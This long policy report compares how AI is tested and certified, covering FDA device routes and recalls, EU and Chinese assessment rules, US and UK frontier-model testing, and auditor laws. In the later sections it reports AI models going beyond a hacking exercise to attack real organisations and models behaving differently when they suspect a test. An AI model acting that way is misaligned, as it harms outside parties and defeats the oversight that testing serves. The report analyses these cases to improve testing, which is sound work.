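The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). A device's route to market depends on its class and on whether a similar device is already on sale. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) counts how many of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024 took each route.

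| Route | Which devices | What the company must show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly class II, with a similar device already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the earlier one | 877 (97.1%) |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no similar device on sale | The device is safe and effective under rules that the FDA writes for its type | 22 (2.4%) |
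| Premarket approval | Class III | The device is safe and effective, normally with evidence from clinical trials | 2 (0.2%) |

The other two were exempt from 510(k) review.

To get 510(k) clearance for software that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, a company compares it with an earlier product, called the "predicate". The company must show that the two have the same intended use and that any technical differences raise no new kinds of safety question. It would typically test the software on stored X-rays that radiologists have already labelled. It may never have to try the software on a new patient, because 510(k) has no general requirement for clinical testing.

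De Novo applications more often need clinical data because there is no predicate. Once the FDA authorises a De Novo device, other companies can use it as a predicate and take the easier route.

The 510(k) route works well for products that change little from one model to the next, but less well for AI, because two programs with the same purpose and design can perform very differently if their developers trained them on data from different patients. Windecker and colleagues add that the rules let a company use a voluntarily recalled device as its predicate. They are especially worried about implants. The FDA cleared all six AI implants on the list through 510(k), and manufacturers later recalled two of them, though six devices are too few to estimate a recall rate.

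### Approving updates in advance

Companies want to improve their software often, and a new submission for each significant update would take months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a range of future updates along with the original product. The first plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One early plan covered Caption Guidance, software that helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart.

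A plan has three parts. For the X-ray software, they might look like this:

- *The changes.* The company may retrain the model to work with three more makes of X-ray machine.
- *The method.* The company tests each update on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. The update must find at least 90% of collapsed lungs on every make of machine and raise false alarms on at most 5% of healthy patients. Otherwise the old version stays in use.
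- *The risks.* The company explains how retraining could do harm, for instance by making the software worse on the original machines, and how the tests would detect this.

If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can release any update that follows it without asking again. The company could not use this plan to make the software detect pneumonia as well, or to let it rule out a collapsed lung without a radiologist, because these changes would alter the intended use.

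A fixed pass mark prevents small declines from adding up over successive updates. If the plan let each update be up to two percentage points worse than the version before it, five updates could all pass and still reduce the share of collapsed lungs found from 92% to 82%.

The same decline can happen across companies under 510(k) if each new product is slightly worse than its predicate. Congress addressed one form of this problem by requiring that, when a predicate has a change control plan, later companies compare their products with the version the FDA reviewed, not an updated one.

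The AI Act's exception for changes planned at the first assessment works in a similar way, but notified bodies have yet to apply it.

### Europe's private assessors

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the manufacturer of the X-ray software hires a notified body, and no government agency reviews the software before sale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment needs a notified body because it is in at least class IIa, the second lowest of four. For class IIa, the notified body may examine the files of a representative selection of the company's products, whereas the FDA reviews each submission.

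As written, the MDR requires more clinical evidence than 510(k), because every device needs a clinical evaluation. This does not always require a new study, since the manufacturer can sometimes use published data about an equivalent device.

It is hard to tell whether the European rule produces better evidence in practice. Windecker and colleagues point out that Europe has no dedicated public list of AI devices like the FDA's. Manufacturers must publish a summary of their clinical evidence only for implants and class III devices, which leaves out most software that reads scans. The studies below therefore all cover American authorisations.

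According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, devices that need a notified body under the MDR must also meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from August 2028, while some class I devices that manufacturers assess themselves may not have to. The European Parliament had proposed moving medical devices to Section B of the Act's Annex I, as the Digital Omnibus did with machinery, but legislators left them in Section A, so manufacturers will have to satisfy both laws. The industry association MedTech Europe complained in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI had won an exemption after "sustained pressure from Germany".

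This may change, because in December 2025 the Commission separately proposed an amendment to the MDR that would also move medical devices to Section B. The AI Act would then apply to them only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Manufacturers and notified bodies, which are already scarce, therefore have to prepare for a double assessment that legislators might remove before it begins.

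### What evidence authorised devices had

Windecker and colleagues read the public documents for all 903 devices in their study. The shares in this table are of all 903.

| What the public documents reported | Devices |
|---|---|
| A clinical performance study | 505 (56%) |
| That no such study took place | 218 (24%) |
| Nothing either way | 180 (20%) |
| A study that followed new patients (prospective or randomised) | 53 (6%) |
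| Results by sex | 145 (16%) |
| Results by age group | 117 (13%) |

Of the 505 clinical performance studies, at least 193 were retrospective, meaning they used existing patient records or images, and 259 did not specify their design. Only 183 reported sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the device detects. Without that figure, a hospital can't work out how many cases the device would miss.

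A company may have given the FDA results by age and sex that never appeared in the public summary, so missing results don't prove that nobody did the analysis. But a children's hospital can't use unpublished results to choose between two products.

Lunde (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for prospective trials of each AI medical device authorised up to December 2025. The paper, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reports registered trials for 34 of the devices. Only three had been through a study of outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

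The figure of 34 probably understates how much prospective research companies did. Windecker and colleagues found 53 prospective or randomised studies for a smaller set of devices, so companies evidently did not register some studies or registered them in ways that are hard to link to a product.

The figure of three is more troubling, though not every device needs an outcome trial. Software that measures the size of a heart chamber can be useful if its measurements are accurate. But software that moves urgent scans to the front of the queue helps patients only if someone then treats them sooner, and a test on stored images can't show whether that happens.

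### How often companies recalled devices, and how soon

Two studies compared the FDA's list of AI devices with its recall records: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
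|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950, up to November 2024 | 903, up to August 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance | Half of the recalled devices had their recall within 458 days |
| Link with clinical evidence | The odds of recall were 2.8 times as high without reported validation | Companies recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical study and 2.6% of those with one |

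The timing figures make recalls look earlier than they are. Many AI devices are new, and a device cleared in 2023 can't yet have had a recall in its fifth year. Lee and colleagues say that the share of recalls occurring in the first year after clearance is about double the share for all 510(k) devices, but part of the difference may be because AI devices are newer.

They also estimated recall rates adjusted for how long each device had been on sale. By this estimate, companies recalled 3.4% of devices within one year and 8.2% within five. The increase after the first year averages about 1.2 percentage points a year, so the first year does seem to be the riskiest.

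The link with clinical evidence is less certain than it appears in the table. Companies recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only devices. Some of the recalled devices may have had faults in physical parts that no study of the AI would have found. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty, but not for hardware.

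Ren and colleagues did adjust for hardware, and the gap shrank. They estimated that an otherwise typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Their statistical method is designed to pull weak effects towards zero, so the real difference could be larger. Clinical testing could plausibly prevent recalls, but these studies don't establish that it does.

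Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that large companies have more customers, so more people might notice a fault.

Ren and colleagues recorded whether each device was eligible for review by an FDA-accredited private body instead of the FDA, and about half were. Their figures can't be used to compare the quality of private and FDA review, because eligible devices may still have been reviewed by the FDA.

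### What a recall shows

A recall in the United States can be a software repair or a new warning in the instructions, and the product often stays in use. A recall shows that someone noticed a problem and the company acted on it. Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, so users or manufacturers notice some of these errors. But when software misses a small tumour, the patient may not learn of it for a year, and perhaps nobody will connect the delay with the software.

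Safety reports cannot replace performance checks. Ren and colleagues searched an American database of problem reports and the safety notices of 18 European countries. They found no reports or notices for 826 of the 903 devices, including 22 of the 43 that had been recalled. Companies can also correct an error in a routine update without calling it a recall.

A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that devices work well. Poor accuracy alone does not make hospitals stop using a product. The first Epic sepsis model, for example, stayed in use for years.

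Thirty-one devices had reports of problems with how people used them, and companies recalled 12 of those devices. A test on stored scans would not reveal such problems.

### Devices built on language models

The software for collapsed lungs gives one of two answers about each X-ray, but a patient can ask a language model almost anything, and it can produce almost any text. In August 2026, the FDA acknowledged that for generative AI devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for its usual testing to be practical (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

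Companies have so far passed FDA review by limiting what their models can do. In September 2026, DeepHealth announced clearance for software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The cleared product only detects suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays and marks where they are, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). An assessor can therefore test it much like older software.

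UpDoc, an app that helps adults with diabetes adjust their insulin, uses a language model to talk with the patient and a fixed algorithm to calculate the dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. According to the law firm Steptoe, the FDA cleared the app in the same category as drug dose calculators. This design removes the risk that the model invents a dose, but the model may still record a spoken blood sugar reading of 115 as 150 and pass the wrong number to the algorithm.

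The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025. In June 2026 the company announced it as the first cleared software with "patient-facing" language models, but in September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. The FDA may regard UpDoc as a dose calculator with a conversational interface. The agency plans to identify devices with language models in a future version of its list, which should make such claims easier to check.

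For devices with freer outputs, the FDA has only a discussion paper. It is considering a "competency-based" approach that borrows from how doctors qualify. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes two stages:

1. In benchmarking, the device takes standard tests of its clinical knowledge, analysis and safety behaviour.
2. In clinical confirmation, assessors check it under more realistic conditions. They might run it alongside normal care without showing anyone its answers, have actors play patients, or ask doctors to judge its output.

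Assessors would examine the finished product rather than the underlying model. They would ask for more evidence when a device acts more independently and when its mistakes could do more harm. So a device that explains a test result would need less evidence than one that changes a prescription by itself.

The comparison with doctors has limits. An exam can cover a small part of medicine because a student who answers its questions well usually understands related ones too. A language model may answer a hard question correctly and fail an easier version with different wording, so the same score is weaker evidence of its ability. Doctors can also lose their licences, which gives them a reason to be careful when nobody is examining them.

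Lenz objects that the FDA asks how to test these devices but does not discuss how a company should decide what is good enough when the outputs vary. Lenz argues that this question should come first. Covington notes that the FDA also has not explained how its new risk scale relates to classes I to III.

Many device companies will build on another firm's model and know little about how that firm trained it. The FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily submit confidential files about their models for device companies to refer to in their applications. The agency already does something similar for drugs, where the maker of a capsule can tell the regulator what is in it without telling the drug company. Such a file would help the FDA more than the device company, which would still have to find out when its supplier changed the model.

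### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The most consequential idea in the discussion paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA has said this before about other devices, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so.

The recall studies are a reason for caution, because the usual reporting systems had no record of half of the recalled devices. But the FDA has more active monitoring in mind. Companies might regularly repeat the benchmarks and have doctors review samples of real output, which could reveal errors that no user would report.

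A pilot scheme called TEMPO already makes a similar trade, exempting participants from authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent.

None of this is policy yet. The FDA stresses that its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no expectations about evidence. The agency received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. It has listed AI among its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), but the main guidance took years to follow its first discussion paper on AI in 2019.

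Much medical use of language models needs no authorisation. Many companies make only administrative tools, which do not count as devices. General chatbots are also outside the FDA's authority, although nearly a quarter of language model users in one survey said they had used one for their mental health. The rules depend on what the seller says a product is for, so a therapy app may need clinical evidence while a chatbot that gives the same advice does not.

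### What other AI can borrow

The part of the medical approach that other fields could most easily adopt is reviewing a system for a narrow, defined use. DeepHealth's software is built on general-purpose technology, but it went through an ordinary review because the company asked permission for one task. Tarnwick can do the same with face matching at indoor entrances. The developer of a general-purpose model can't, because its customers decide what to use the model for.

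Testing against measurable outcomes carries over to fewer other kinds of AI. A biopsy or a later scan can often show whether diagnostic software was right. Tarnwick can do nearly as well by testing with volunteers whose identities it knows. This is harder for the provider of recruitment software, because nobody finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. The provider can measure whether the software agrees with human recruiters, but the recruiters may make the same mistakes.

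Other sectors could also publish their decisions, as the FDA does. Researchers could count how often results by age and sex were missing only because the FDA publishes a list of devices and a summary for most of them. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to record accuracy for the groups they intend to serve, so publishing those figures with each certificate would add little work. The concert hall could then see how Tarnwick's software performs on older visitors without asking.

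The 510(k) comparison is a poor model for other AI. If Tarnwick showed that version 4.2 was equivalent to a rival's 2019 product, the hall would still not know whether either product recognised its visitors. Radiologists can also often tell when medical software is wrong, because they have years of training in reading the same X-rays. A guard using Tarnwick's software may have had an afternoon's instruction and has a queue waiting, so is less able to catch its mistakes.

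## Government testing of general-purpose models before release

An assessor can judge Tarnwick's software or a chest X-ray program against its intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The same language model may draft a hospital's letters and check a student's code. The AI Act's conformity assessment covers high-risk systems but not the general-purpose models they may be built on.

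Governments that test such models therefore must choose something else to measure. China looks for prohibited content in a model's training data and answers. The United States and the United Kingdom look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and concentrate on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and those close to them.

| | China | United States | United Kingdom |
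|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer take part? | Yes, if the service could influence public opinion | No, though the government has put pressure on developers in other ways | No |
| What the tests look for | Prohibited content | Hacking ability | Dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology |
| Who runs them | The provider | Federal agencies | The AI Security Institute |
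| Pass mark | Published | None, but a classified threshold decides which models the scheme covers | None |
| After a poor result | The provider has to fix the service | The government may ask for early access | The developer decides what to do |

Compulsory testing covers developers who would rather avoid it, and it forces the government to state explicitly what it wants. Under a voluntary scheme, testers can change their methods quickly when a new danger appears. But developers with something to hide can opt out, and testers have a reason not to upset the companies whose goodwill they depend on.

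### China's security assessment

Seven Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued rules for generative AI services in July 2023. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities before opening it to the public. Because filing must come before release, it works more like a licence than a formality.

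The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, whose English title begins *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets out the details of the assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it, and it took effect in November 2025. It builds on TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, which providers used for the same purpose. The letters GB/T mark the standard as recommended rather than compulsory, but it was written to support filing, so providers that have to file have good reason to follow it.

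The standard lists 31 types of risk. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the state, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply only to sensitive services such as medical information. None of the 31 covers how good a model is at a dangerous skill like hacking.

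A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public must check samples from each source of training data before and after collecting the data. It may not use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then filters the remaining data and tests the finished model.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
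| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data for each medium | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses at least 95% |
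| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | It refuses at most 5% |

The 90% mark and the 5% limit on data sources are requirements in the main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods.

A chatbot that refused every question would pass the first refusal test but fail the second, which checks whether it answers the questions it should. Those questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with topics such as gender and health, so a provider can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all.

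The 90% pass mark applies to questions about the 31 risks, so it does not mean that one in ten ordinary conversations may go wrong. The assessor compares the raw score with 90% without allowing for chance, so a model that answers acceptably only 89% of the time has about a one in six chance of passing a 1,000-question check. If the assessor used the rule Tarnwick set for itself, which requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be at or above the pass mark, a model would need 919 acceptable answers instead of 900.

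An average score can also hide a complete failure on one risk. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. If 50 of its 2,000 questions cover age discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. The chatbot could get all 25 wrong and still score 97.5%.

### Who marks the answers

The provider builds the question banks, writes the rules for recognising a bad answer and can run all the tests itself. This is first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, even though the law requires the testing. The provider must update its question banks at least once a month, which helps keep them current.

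But the standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. It does not require them to keep those questions separate from the ones in the assessment, so a developer may train a model on the same questions used to assess it.

The standard is also a reference for the authorities and outside evaluators. An outsider could use many of its methods, such as sampling the provider's records, interviewing the person in charge of intellectual property or typing questions into the service. But the standard doesn't describe a re-test by the authority, or specify how many questions an official should ask and what happens if the official's result differs from the provider's. An applicant therefore can't tell from the standard alone how much of its assessment the authority will repeat.

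After an important update, the provider has to reassess the model in-house. The standard doesn't define "important", so providers face much the same difficulty as European providers do with substantial modifications.

Companies that have to pass the standard's tests, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped to draft it alongside universities and state bodies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese developers are competing hard and replacing their models quickly.

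China's scheme has weaknesses and serves political censorship, but unlike the American and British schemes, it has published pass marks. Providers can read them in advance, and anyone else can debate whether they are high enough.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models, which is about hacking, gave federal agencies 60 days to do two things.

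The first was to create a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects secret government networks, consults other officials and then decides which models cross the threshold.

The second was to design a voluntary framework for cooperation with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the government may see a model well over a month before ordinary customers do.

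A model that crosses the threshold is covered, meaning that the government wants to examine it and that defenders of important networks may want to use it before attackers can. Being covered does not count as a failure, and the order contains no power to block a release. It also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the agencies had met their deadline. The White House withheld the document, the testing metrics and the starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. It had still not published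 the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*. Conner says it is unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The list of participants is not public either. In August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies had joined (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

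Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a hacking test would help developers train for it and might give attackers ideas. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that nobody outside can catch its errors. It suggests bringing in research centres that the federal government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they have secure buildings and don't depend on developers' money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

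That would separate two jobs that certification bodies also have to keep apart, and a second opinion seems worth the modest burden. It would not help customers much, because the results would presumably remain classified.

### The part played by CAISI

The Commerce Department already had its own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models before release under voluntary arrangements. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have taken part since 2024, and many other leading developers joined later, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes compulsory review.

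The order does not explicitly give CAISI a role. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they only have to consult the Commerce Department, through the head of its standards institute. The order does not end CAISI's own arrangements, so a developer may deal with two groups of federal testers, one at Commerce and one led by the security agencies.

CAISI may also have a new name. In October its British counterpart referred to a partner called the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which appears to be the same body.

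### Pressure outside the framework

The order's promise not to create a licence applies only to that section of the order and doesn't limit what the government may do under other laws. Within two weeks, officials used another law to ban foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the move "chaotic".

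The ban relied on export control law and came after the model went on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the apparent cause was a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Officials had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous.

Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

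The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is therefore voluntary in name only. The group is a political opponent of the administration, and both episodes happened before the framework existed. Still, they give developers a strong reason to accept the government's invitation, because a developer that refuses risks a restriction with no published criteria. A company that fails a European conformity assessment at least receives written reasons and can appeal.

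### What the British institute tests

The UK government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. The institute is a research organisation inside the science ministry, not a regulator. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it has studied more than 30 frontier systems, covering subjects including hacking, chemistry and biology.

Developers give the institute access to some models before release, and it can sometimes test a model with its safeguards switched off. The institute often wants to know what the underlying model could do if somebody got round those safeguards, because a determined criminal will try. A certification body, such as Tarnwick's assessor, instead wants to know how the product on sale behaves, including its safety features.

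A test in July 2026 showed both the value and the dangers of this kind of testing. The institute gave Claude Mythos 5, which was already on the market, a "capture the flag" exercise in which it had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. The testers had disabled the usual safeguards against hacking and deliberately given the model internet access, as a real attacker would have. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

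Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 35%. This rate comes from one exercise under unusual conditions, so it is weak evidence of how often the version with safeguards would do the same for a paying customer. But a model that sometimes attacks strangers during a test is a problem even if the precise rate is unknown.

The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI had a similar incident that July, when its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

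### Why the result is a finding and not a certificate

Certifying a model means confirming that it meets requirements, and there are no agreed requirements for dangerous abilities. If the institute finds that a model can complete 40% of a set of hacking exercises, someone still has to decide whether that is too much. The answer depends on who will have access, what safeguards the developer adds and whether defenders can use the model to repair their systems first. The institute leaves that decision to others. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, but hopes to help establish good practice that could later inform formal standards.

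Testers also have little time. The American framework allows at most 30 days before trusted partners get the model, far less than Spain's notified body usually takes to assess a medical device. Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with models before release than they used to, while the cost of the computing power they need has risen sharply. If testers find nothing after a few days, they may only have run out of time, and a skilled attacker can keep trying for months once the model is released.

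The model can also change after the testers have finished. The developer may train it further, rewrite its standing instructions or add a filter, and each change could make the released version safer or more dangerous than the one the government examined. A certification body would record the difference as a nonconformity, as Tarnwick's did, but in a voluntary scheme no certificate is at stake, so the difference may have no consequences.

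China's scheme avoids the first of these problems because its standard has pass marks. But a provider that meets them has shown only that its chatbot avoided certain kinds of content on questions the provider chose.

An alternative to testing each model is to have outsiders audit the developer's safety practices, which some American states are now trying.

### Models that recognise tests

All these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in the test as it will in use. Tarnwick's face recognition software can't behave differently in a test, because it can't detect that the people walking past are volunteers. But a language model may infer that it is being tested from clues such as an oddly convenient set of files or a company that doesn't seem to exist. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

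On 2 December AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on its pre-release tests. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of cases a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. A pass may therefore show only how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested.

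A model may suspect that it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic tries to measure whether the suspicion changes the model's behaviour by examining its internal activity. In its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains that the company hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without those estimates, readers can't correct the test results for the effect.

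A model may behave better when it suspects a test, but the July incident suggests that this suspicion can also make it behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that when the institute repeated the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

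A tester could compare the runs in which a model suspects a test with those in which it doesn't. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, only about 40 out of 1,000 would show no such suspicion. Even if the model behaved well in all 40, by the rule of three, the true rate of bad behaviour in such runs could still be as high as about 7%. The model may also have recognised the test in some of those 40 runs without writing that down.

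More realistic tests would help, but they also carry risks. One realistic feature of the July exercise, its working internet connection, allowed the model to reach real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated. This is sensible, because Mythos 5 wrongly decided that real people were simulated, and a model could make the same mistake in ordinary use. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a simulation deserves less weight, since the suspicion may have caused it, so for now government testers can learn more from a model that misbehaves than from one that passes.

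## Laws that license or require independent AI auditors

Legislators can set rules for the auditors who assess AI developers, or require developers to hire them, without deciding how good at hacking a model may be. California passed two laws in 2026 that set rules for auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Illinois passed SB 315, which requires developers to hire auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would do both. Virginia has so far only passed a law to study the subject, HB 797.

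None of these measures requires a certificate for each model before release. Developers change general-purpose models so often that a certificate like Tarnwick's would soon be out of date. A company's procedures for deciding whether a model is safe enough change more slowly, so an annual audit of them stays current for longer.

| Measure | Must anyone have an audit? | Who may do it | What the auditor examines | Status |
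|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (California) | No | Auditors can apply for designation by the state | The risks of an AI system or model | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | No | From 2029, only registered auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | Law; registry due by 1 January 2029 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, large frontier developers, every year | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Whether the developer complied with the law's safety section | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 |
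| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Yes, large frontier developers, every year, with more for the largest | A competent third party and, for the largest, also a licensed body | Whether the developer followed its own rules and, for the largest, whether those rules are adequate | Bill in a House committee |

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom approved both Californian laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must publish application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. It must at least consider whether an applicant:

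- can assess the risks of an AI system or model and choose suitable methods for doing so
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- manages its conflicts of interest
- is free of the control of the companies it assesses.

An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

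These criteria resemble the EU's requirements for notified bodies. However, EU notified bodies assess systems against requirements in the AI Act, while each IVO applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could examine the same model differently and reach different conclusions. The agency must convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help it identify standards.

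The law's January 2028 deadline applies to the rules, and the law sets no date for designating the first IVO. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article reposted by the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, incorrectly reported that the state must certify IVOs by that deadline.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The registry must open by that date, which is also when the agency starts issuing registration numbers, so auditors could face a rush if it opens late.

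Registration is much easier to get than designation. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor must pay a fee, list its qualifications, and describe its services and working methods. The law sets rules of conduct for auditors and makes them responsible for having competent staff, but unlike accreditation, it does not require the agency to test their competence before registering them.

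An auditor may not assess its own work, and an employee who helped run a developer's safety programme may not audit that programme for the next 12 months. Each report must describe any deficiencies and any evidence the auditor couldn't get, and the auditor must keep its supporting records for ten years. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the violation or contest the decision. Licensed accountants meet the independence and reporting rules by following their own professional standards, and their licensing board investigates complaints.

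Legislators weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. Earlier versions banned this for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit.

### What counts as a covered AI audit

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" that are necessary for an AI system or model to comply with state law. For example, an audit could assess whether a frontier developer follows the safety framework that California already requires it to publish.

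An earlier version of SB 813 covered audits of whether the AI itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final wording focuses on the organisation instead. If Tarnwick sold its software in California and hired a laboratory to count missed faces, the laboratory would probably not need to register, because it would be measuring performance rather than checking controls. A firm that audited Tarnwick's procedures for complying with a Californian privacy law would probably need to register.

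An earlier version of AB 1405 covered only audits that a state statute required, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The final definition drops that condition, so it can also include audits that companies buy voluntarily.

Neither law requires anyone to have an audit. SB 813 states that companies need not hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop or operate AI in the state. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary and the law as the first of its kind in the country. Demand for audits will have to come from customers, insurers, other laws, or developers who want to prove claims about their systems.

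### The legal protection that SB 813 lost

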